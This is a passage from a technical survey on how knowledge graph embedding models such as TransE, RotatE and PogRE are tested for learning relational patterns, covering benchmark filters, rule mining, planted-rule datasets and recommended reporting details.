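This probably works because of the direct-link filter. If a training triple already links the 1980 Olympics to gymnastics through the near-duplicate relation, the filter has removed any test triple that links them. Gymnastics then can't be the expected answer to a test question, even though it is a correct one. Subtracting the evidence for such answers lowers their rank, which lets the expected answer rank higher. Here it also ranks canoe slalom first, above several sports that were part of the 1980 Games,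 although canoe slalom was not.

Two other results fit this explanation. SPA left DistMult's MRR on symmetric relations at 0.264, because DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score. On composition, which the filter doesn't affect, no model gained more than 0.002. A model can therefore score higher on a pattern's relations by using the pattern to rule out true answers that the dataset's makers removed.

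### Mining rules from a model's own predictions

Chin, Dang and colleagues (2021) observe in *What is learned in knowledge graph embeddings* that researchers often attribute the success of embedding models to learning logical rules between relations. A rank is poor evidence of this because it depends only on the position of one expected answer. Another approach is to take all the triples a model scores as plausible, including those not in the dataset, and check which patterns they follow.

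Krishnan and Rivero (2024), in *A Method for Assessing Inference Patterns Captured by Embedding Models*, developed such a test. It needs only a model's predictions, not its vectors, so it works for any kind of model:

1. While the model answers the test questions, collect the triples that it finds plausible.
2. Treat these triples as a new knowledge graph and look for patterns in it.
3. Measure how far those patterns overlap with the patterns in the original graph.

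DistMult confuses "tree" and "sugar maple" as hypernyms of "maple". If it does the same for other words, many hypernym triples in the new graph will be the reverse of triples in WordNet. The test could then show that the relation is partly symmetric in DistMult's graph, although it is antisymmetric in WordNet. These mistakes also lower MRR, but MRR doesn't show that they have a common cause.

If the new graph contains only answers to test questions, it will never include (USA, nationality, Obama), even though DistMult scores that triple as high as (Obama, nationality, USA).

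An earlier paper from the same project, *A Model-Agnostic Method to Interpret Link Prediction Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023), uses rules mined from the plausible triples as a summary of the model's behaviour. It measures the quality of the summary by precision, P, and recall, R. Precision is the share of the rules' predictions that the model also finds plausible, and recall is the share of the model's plausible triples that the rules predict. The Fβ score combines them:

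Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. Suppose a model rates 1,000 triples as plausible, and a set of rules predicts 500 triples, 400 of which are among the 1,000. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.4, and the score with β = 1 is 0.53. Adding more rules can raise recall but may lower precision. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, and the paper studies two approximate methods for it.

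In the experiments, several models captured the expected meaning of the relations, and the models shared a set of predictions. Comparing models by Fβ score gave different results from comparing them by rank. This is expected because Fβ measures how well rules describe a model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are true. A model that consistently applied a false rule could get a high Fβ score and a low MRR.

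### Testing for over-generalization

Kim and Kim test for the opposite fault, a model that applies a pattern too widely. One way is to inspect the relation vectors directly. PairRE gives each relation one vector for the head, rH, and one for the tail, rT, and tries to make h ∘ rH equal to t ∘ rT. If it fits a composition exactly, then

r1T ∘ r2T ∘ r3H − r1H ∘ r2H ∘ r3T = 0.

This condition does not depend on the entities, so if it holds, the composition holds for all of them. Kim and Kim calculated the difference for the two nationality rules and the two prequel rules discussed earlier. The values were concentrated near zero for all four, although the nationality rules have thousands of instances in total and the prequel rules have only 35. They conclude that PairRE treats the rare and unreliable rules as universal too.

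A comparison with three unrelated relations would make this more convincing. Each term in the formula is a product of three numbers, so if those numbers are small, the difference will be close to zero whether or not the relations form a pattern. For example, if the numbers are about 0.1, each product is about 0.001.

Their main test extends the distance ratio described earlier from the two prequel rules to patterns throughout the graph. It has four steps:

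1. Choose patterns by their number of instances, for example all those with ten or fewer.
2. Find every body instance of these patterns in the graph and write down the conclusion that it predicts.
3. Discard conclusions that are in the training set, and divide the rest into "true" ones, which are elsewhere in the graph, and "false" ones, which are not in it.
4. Divide the average distance of the true conclusions by the average distance of the false ones.

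If the average distances are 6 and 8, the ratio is 0.75. The lower the ratio, the better the model separates true conclusions from false ones. On FB15k-237, the results were:

| Model | Patterns with up to 10 instances | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.795 |
| RotatE | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| PairRE | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.651 |
| CompoundE | 0.744 | 0.711 | 0.638 |
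| PogRE | 0.707 | 0.681 | 0.618 |

PogRE has the lowest ratio in every column, but the comparison with TransE exaggerates the effect of Kim and Kim's remedy. CompoundE is PogRE without the full matrix that is supposed to prevent over-generalization. Its ratio for the rarest patterns is already 0.744, so about three quarters of the difference between TransE and PogRE has some other cause. Adding the matrix lowers the ratio by another 0.037, to 0.707. When more common patterns are included, the matrix lowers it by only 0.020, as one would expect if the matrix mainly restrains rare patterns.

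The ratio also depends on the scale of the distances. Average distances of 4 and 6 give a ratio of 0.67, while 9 and 11 give 0.82, although the gap is 2 in both cases and the ranking could be identical. Training compares each distance with a fixed margin, and a larger margin can push all the distances up and bring the ratio closer to 1, so it is hard to use the ratio to compare models trained with different margins.

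Some of the "false" conclusions must be true facts that Freebase lacks or that the filter removed, so a model that correctly scores them as plausible gets a worse ratio. WN18RR and YAGO3-10 each had fewer than ten true conclusions, so Kim and Kim ran the test only on FB15k-237.

They also compared the models' MRR on test triples where over-generalization could lower the correct answer's rank, because a pattern with its body in the training set predicts at least one competing answer. PogRE scored higher than TransE, RotatE, PairRE and CompoundE on all three datasets, however rare or common the patterns were. But PogRE also has a higher MRR than these models on the full test sets, so we would need to know whether its lead is larger on these triples than on the others before attributing it to differences in over-generalization.

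### Where the remedy fails

PogRE decides how widely to apply a pattern by how many independent entities follow it. This should fail in two situations: when a universal pattern has few instances, and when a pattern that holds only locally has many. Kim and Kim collected examples of both, using the length of the entity vectors as the dividing line, which is 1,000 for WN18RR and YAGO3-10 and 1,500 for FB15k-237. The table gives the MRR on test triples with the relations concerned:

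| Model | Universal but rare: WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 | Local but frequent: YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.242 | 0.103 | 0.213 | 0.088 |
| RotatE | 0.661 | 0.121 | 0.377 | 0.131 |
| PairRE | 0.657 | 0.125 | 0.303 | 0.155 |
| CompoundE | 0.660 | 0.166 | 0.301 | 0.185 |
| PogRE | 0.686 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.172 |

The clearest failure is on YAGO3-10. PogRE's overall MRR there is 0.061 higher than RotatE's, but its MRR is 0.094 lower on the universal but rare relations, which include the one between neighbouring places. RotatE would have the higher overall MRR on a test set with a much larger share of such relations.

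PogRE scores below CompoundE on FB15k-237, and Kim and Kim attribute this to the same failure. That explanation is doubtful because these test triples have no reverse in training, so generalizing symmetry more widely would not directly supply the answers. PogRE also beats RotatE on this dataset, even though RotatE applies symmetry universally.

PogRE has the best score on the two WN18RR relations, similar_to and also_see, although both have few instances. Kim and Kim suggest that similar_to is easy, and that the 828 instances of also_see are enough because PogRE also extends a pattern to entities with similar vectors.

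Both of the frequent but local patterns involve the relation isLocatedIn, which is symmetric in one and the inverse of hasCapital in the other. Because these patterns have more instances than the vectors have coordinates, PogRE may apply them everywhere, and it scores slightly below CompoundE. Kim and Kim plan to use the meaning of relations as well as their frequency.

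## Choosing datasets that test inference directly

Test triples grouped by the pattern of their relation may not follow from the training set, but a dataset built to test the pattern can ensure that they do. For the birthplace rule, the training set needs some people with a known birthplace, country of birth and nationality, because a model can learn the rule only from complete examples. It also needs the birthplace and its country for each person in the test set, so that the model can infer their nationality. A random split doesn't guarantee that the training set will meet either requirement.

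Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, require both. They point out that InferWiki, an earlier benchmark based on Wikidata, puts all the conclusions of its rules in the test set, so the training set has no complete examples of those rules.

The false answers matter too. Suppose the rule to learn is

parent(x, y) ∧ gives_birth(x, y) ⇒ mother(x, y),

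and a model instead learns that every parent is a mother. It will still accept every true test triple. Only a false triple that names a father as the mother can expose the mistake, and replacing the mother with a random entity will hardly ever produce one.

### The Countries tasks

The Countries dataset has only two relations, neighborOf and locatedIn, and 272 entities: 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions. The model must predict which region a country is in. With c for a country, s for a subregion and r for a region, the three tasks require these rules:

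- S1: locatedIn(c, s) ∧ locatedIn(s, r) ⇒ locatedIn(c, r)
- S2: neighborOf(c1, c2) ∧ locatedIn(c2, r) ⇒ locatedIn(c1, r)
- S3: neighborOf(c1, c2) ∧ locatedIn(c2, s) ∧ locatedIn(s, r) ⇒ locatedIn(c1, r)

In S1, the model can infer that France is in Europe because France is in Western Europe and Western Europe is in Europe. In S2, France's subregion is missing, so the model has to rely on the region of a neighbour such as Germany. In S3, Germany's region is also missing, so the model must infer it from Germany's subregion.

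*LineaRE* gives results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every true triple scores higher than every false one:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ComplEx | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| RotatE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LineaRE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

ComplEx can't represent composition, yet it has a perfect score on S1 and a nearly perfect one on S2. If TransE embeds a country, its subregion and its region as c, s and r, and locatedIn as v, an exact fit to S1 requires s = c + v, r = s + v and r = c + v, so v must be zero and the three entities share one point. RotatE's angles for locatedIn must be zero for the same reason. This doesn't lower the score, because a model only has to place each country closer to its own region than to the other four. Placing linked entities near each other may therefore be enough for a high score,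 without composing relations.

The rule in S2 also has exceptions, such as Egypt and Israel, which are neighbours in different regions. Liu and colleagues note that Countries has no false triples designed to detect a model that learned the wrong rule. A perfect score on Countries is therefore weak evidence that a model composes relations, although a poor score is still a warning sign.

### Synthetic graphs

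In a synthetic graph, researchers control how many instances of a pattern to include and what else the graph contains. In *Investigating the logical inference capabilities of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, Choudhary (2019) generated separate graphs for five patterns: symmetry, inversion, equivalence (r1(x, y) ⇒ r2(x, y)), composition of a relation with itself, and composition of different relations. The triples in a rule's body go into the training set, and the conclusion to be predicted goes into the test set.

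Choudhary varied both the number of entities and the length of the vectors, which helps to separate causes of failure that are hard to distinguish on FB15k-237. If a model fails with short vectors but succeeds with long ones, its scoring function can represent the pattern but needs longer vectors to do so. If it fails at every length and with any number of examples, the scoring function is a more likely cause.

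*On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models* (2017) starts with properties of a single relation and then moves to artificial family trees, where relations depend on one another in known ways. For example, the mother of someone's mother is their grandmother.

A graph with only perfect rules is much easier than Freebase, so Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, included triples that follow no rule. They found that embedding models can learn rules from synthetic graphs, but less well as the noise increases. Graph theory predicts a sudden change at a critical level of noise, and they observed one in their experiments. A model that learns a pattern from a clean graph may therefore fail to learn it from a noisy one.

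### Rules planted in real graphs

Liu and colleagues combine real graphs with artificial rules. They built 37 benchmarks, 31 of them from the triples of FB15k-237 and WN18RR and six from an artificial graph about universities. Each of the 31 tests one pattern, and the construction has four steps:

1. Fill the pattern's template with relations from the graph and keep the rules with the most body instances (the paper calls this number the support). For FB15k-237, they kept 50 symmetry rules and 200 composition rules.
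2. Apply each rule once to the whole graph, and sample up to 200 conclusions that are not already there. For WN18RR, the limit is 2,000.
3. Put the original graph and 80% of the sampled conclusions in the training set, and divide the rest equally between the validation and test sets.
4. Add as many false triples to each set as it has true ones.

The rules don't have to make sense. One of the paper's examples is that anyone who speaks a language is located in it. Nonsensical rules are useful for testing language models, because the models can't have memorized statements that follow from them.

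Liu and colleagues propose three ways to make false triples that are harder than random replacements. The simplest combines relations from the rules' conclusions with entities from the rules' bodies. Position-aware corruption replaces an entity in a conclusion with another that occurs in the same position of the same relation, so a false nationality would be another country rather than a film. Query-guided sampling removes part of a rule's body and uses what the shortened rule predicts. In the example about mothers, it would produce the father.

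They tested eight programs, including BoxE, which represents relations as boxes. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. These results use position-aware corruption:

| AUC, % | FB15k-237: symmetry | Inversion | Composition | WN18RR: symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
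| TransE | 47.0 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 99.7 |
| DistMult | 97.5 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 82.3 | 88.4 | 95.4 |
| ComplEx | 73.0 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| RotatE | 86.8 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 99.1 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| BoxE | 92.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 99.7 |
| AnyBURL | 96.0 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

TransE and RotatE lead DistMult and ComplEx by more than 16 points on composition in FB15k-237. This gap is evidence that the ability to represent composition matters, and it is better evidence than any score on the ordinary FB15k-237 test set, where the same models are much closer together. The result on the WN18RR version is less clear, since DistMult reaches 95.4% there even though it cannot represent composition.

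The symmetry scores are harder to interpret. DistMult can score 97.5% on FB15k-237 without learning symmetry, because its formula gives a triple and its reverse the same score. TransE scores below chance, probably because of entity types. For a relation from films to genres, a planted reversal puts a genre in the head position and a film in the tail position, so TransE's vector points the wrong way. A false triple will often have a film in both positions, and two films may fit the vector better than a genre and a film do.

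A test that compares true triples with sampled false ones can miss faults that show up when entities are ranked. TransE scored 98.8% on such a test on WN18RR, even though it can't represent symmetry. It wrongly ranks a word paired with itself first, but the sampled false triples will rarely include such a pair. When Liu and colleagues ranked entities instead, TransE's MRR was 0.313, about half of RotatE's 0.616.

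The training set also gives the planted rules little support. Each symmetry rule for FB15k-237 adds about 160 reversed triples to the training set. The average relation has about 1,300 triples, and Liu and colleagues chose the largest relations, so unless a relation was already symmetric, the rule holds for at most about one in eight of its training triples. A model has to extend a rule that seems to fail most of the time, which is close to what Kim and Kim call over-generalization.

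The construction may even penalize correct answers. Most rules have more conclusions than the 200 sampled, and the procedure, as the paper describes it, rejects a candidate false triple only if it is already in the dataset. It could therefore label some of the unsampled conclusions as false.

The choice of false triples affects the scores. On intersection, the pattern in the example about mothers, the eight programs averaged an AUC of 96.0% on FB15k-237 with random replacements and 85.6% with query-guided replacements.

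A model can get a high AUC without learning the planted rules exactly, as AnyBURL's results show. For composition on FB15k-237, its rules implied 95% of the planted rules, but its list included only 34% in their exact form. The other implied rules followed from simpler ones, which can also predict things that the planted rules don't. AnyBURL can't represent intersection rules, yet its rules implied 90.5% of those planted. Researchers can check for simpler rules by reading a rule-mining program's output, but they have to test an embedding model on false triples that those simpler rules would predict.

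### Datasets and tests for separate patterns

Another approach is to extract the triples that belong to each pattern from an existing graph. Sadeghi, Abdul Malik and colleagues did this in *Relational Pattern Benchmarking on the Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Task* (2021), making 32 datasets from FB15k and WN18. The datasets cover symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and equivalence (called "inference" in the paper). The paper defines composition but has no dataset for it.

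There are four versions for each pattern and source, depending on whether the test entities occur in training. One version has only seen entities in its test triples, another has only unseen entities, and a third has one unseen entity in each test triple. In the fourth, half the test triples have seen entities and half have unseen ones. Models such as TransE and RotatE score close to zero when every test entity is unseen, so only the version with seen entities can test whether they have learned a pattern.

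Even that version gives results that are hard to interpret. On the FB15k data, RotatE had an MRR of 0.850 for symmetry but only 0.007 for inversion, although it can represent both and reaches 0.797 on the whole of FB15k. The inversion dataset has only about 45 training triples per relation, and the paper doesn't require the inverse of each test triple to be in training. The low score could come from either of these or from the training settings. (One figure for WN18 must be wrong. It gives RotatE an MRR of 0.979 for symmetry with a Hits@10 of 75.1%, which would limit the MRR to about 0.77.)

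The antisymmetry datasets have a more basic problem, since an antisymmetry rule can't supply a missing entity. A better test would check whether a model rejects the reverse of a known triple.

Behavioural testing, which Ben Rim and colleagues adapted from software engineering, allows this kind of check. A tester chooses a capability, writes cases that require it and looks only at the model's answers. Ben Rim and colleagues based their cases on the schemas of existing knowledge graphs, which describe what each relation means and what it can link. If a schema declares marriage symmetric, for example, a test could give the model one direction of a marriage and check whether it predicts the other. One model that came second to last on the original test set was the best at one of the capabilities they tested, so a user who needed that capability but chose by overall score would have rejected it.

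### Larger real graphs

YAGO3-10 is a useful addition to the standard pair. It has 123,182 entities, 37 relations and about nine training triples per entity, which puts it between WN18RR, with two, and FB15k-237, with 19. The table compares its patterns under both counting methods, using the 97% counts from *Bringing Light Into the Dark* and those without a threshold from Kim and Kim:

| | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
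|---|---|---|---|
| Training triples | 272,115 | 86,835 | 1,079,040 |
| Symmetric relations at 97% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Composite relations at 97% | 147 | 1 | 3 |
| Symmetry patterns, no threshold | 44 | 5 | 12 |
| Inversion patterns, no threshold | 280 | 10 | 17 |
| Composition patterns, no threshold | 5,873 | 35 | 318 |

A larger graph is not necessarily a better test of composition. YAGO3-10 has far more training triples than FB15k-237, but its compositions are much less varied, partly because it has fewer relations to combine. More than half of its 318 composition patterns have ten or fewer instances.

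YAGO3-10 separates models more clearly. Kim and Kim list scores on all three datasets for six models, including RotatE, HAKE and their own PogRE. The gap between the highest and lowest MRR is 0.034 on WN18RR, 0.049 on FB15k-237 and 0.143 on YAGO3-10. SpeedE beats RotatE by 0.017 on WN18RR but trails it by 0.082 on YAGO3-10. The wider gaps could reflect training choices as much as relation patterns, but they show that a ranking of models on WN18RR and FB15k-237 may not hold on another dataset.

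The dataset also needs a check for direct links. Kim and Kim count 1,743 instances in which hasCapital and isLocatedIn connect the same two places in opposite directions. If (France, hasCapital, Paris) is in the training set and (Paris, isLocatedIn, France) is in the test set, a model needs only a one-step rule to predict the test triple.

The benchmark ogbl-wikikg2, taken from Wikidata, has 2.5 million entities. It is split by date, so models train on older links and predict newer ones, which is closer to real use than a random split. But ranking every entity in a graph this large would take a lot of computation, so the standard test compares the correct answer with only 500 randomly chosen entities.

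Douglas and colleagues show that ranking the correct answer against a random sample of entities can make a question easy. About 250 of the dataset's 2,500,000 Wikidata entities are languages, so a sample of 500 contains 0.05 languages on average. When the question is which language a person speaks, the correct answer is usually the only language on the list. A program that ignored the head entity and ranked answers by how often they occur with the relation had an MRR of 0.23 on tail questions.

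They also tested how much TransE's score on this graph depends on its relations. In one experiment, they froze the relation vectors and trained only the entity vectors, so training could not adjust r3 to match r1 + r2. In another, they gave every relation the same label. They then repeated both with harder false answers, half of them drawn according to how often they occur with the relation:

| TransE on ogbl-wikikg2, MRR | Random false answers | Harder false answers |
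|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Relation vectors frozen | almost unchanged | 0.09 |
| All relations given one label | 0.36 | 0.06 |

With random false answers, TransE keeps more than 80% of its score even when it can't distinguish one relation from another. It must get many answers right based on which entities are connected or how common they are. With harder false answers, it keeps less than half its score under the same condition, so the relations matter more. Researchers can run both experiments on any dataset before treating its scores as evidence of inference.

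A test on planted rules can show that a model is able to learn a pattern under controlled conditions, but not how often the facts people need follow such a pattern. Scores on a real graph measure how well the model fills actual gaps, though they depend on frequency, entity types and direct links as well as inference. A paper that attributes a higher score on FB15k-237 to better composition should therefore also show that the model improves on planted compositions with misleading false answers, and that it improves more on real test questions with a reliable composition in the training set than on the remaining questions.

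### What to report beside the score

Five details would let readers judge how much a score depends on a pattern. Here they are for RotatE on WN18RR, where its MRR is 0.476, and for symmetry:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Split | Standard split, with the 210 test triples whose words are missing from training |
| Confidence threshold | 0.92, computed on training triples |
| Minimum support | 11 pattern instances |
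| Share of test triples the pattern can answer | 34.65% have their reverse in training |
| Rule baseline | MRR of 0.347 from reversing triples alone; 0.494 from AnyBURL |

A paper should describe its split because removing the 210 triples can raise a model's score. The threshold and minimum support determine which relations count as symmetric, so counts from different papers can't be compared without them. The paper should also state which sets the threshold applies to.

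A paper that reports a share of test triples should count only those supported by an instance of the rule's body in the training set, not every triple of a symmetric relation. For composition, it should also state the longest path allowed, whether paths may run backwards and how reliable a rule must be. On FB15k-237, the share can be 90.40% or 14% depending on these choices.

The baselines should include a program that uses only the pattern being tested and a full rule-based program, both run on the same split. For example, RotatE's MRR is 0.129 higher than that of a program that only reverses triples, but 0.018 lower than that of AnyBURL, a full rule-based program.
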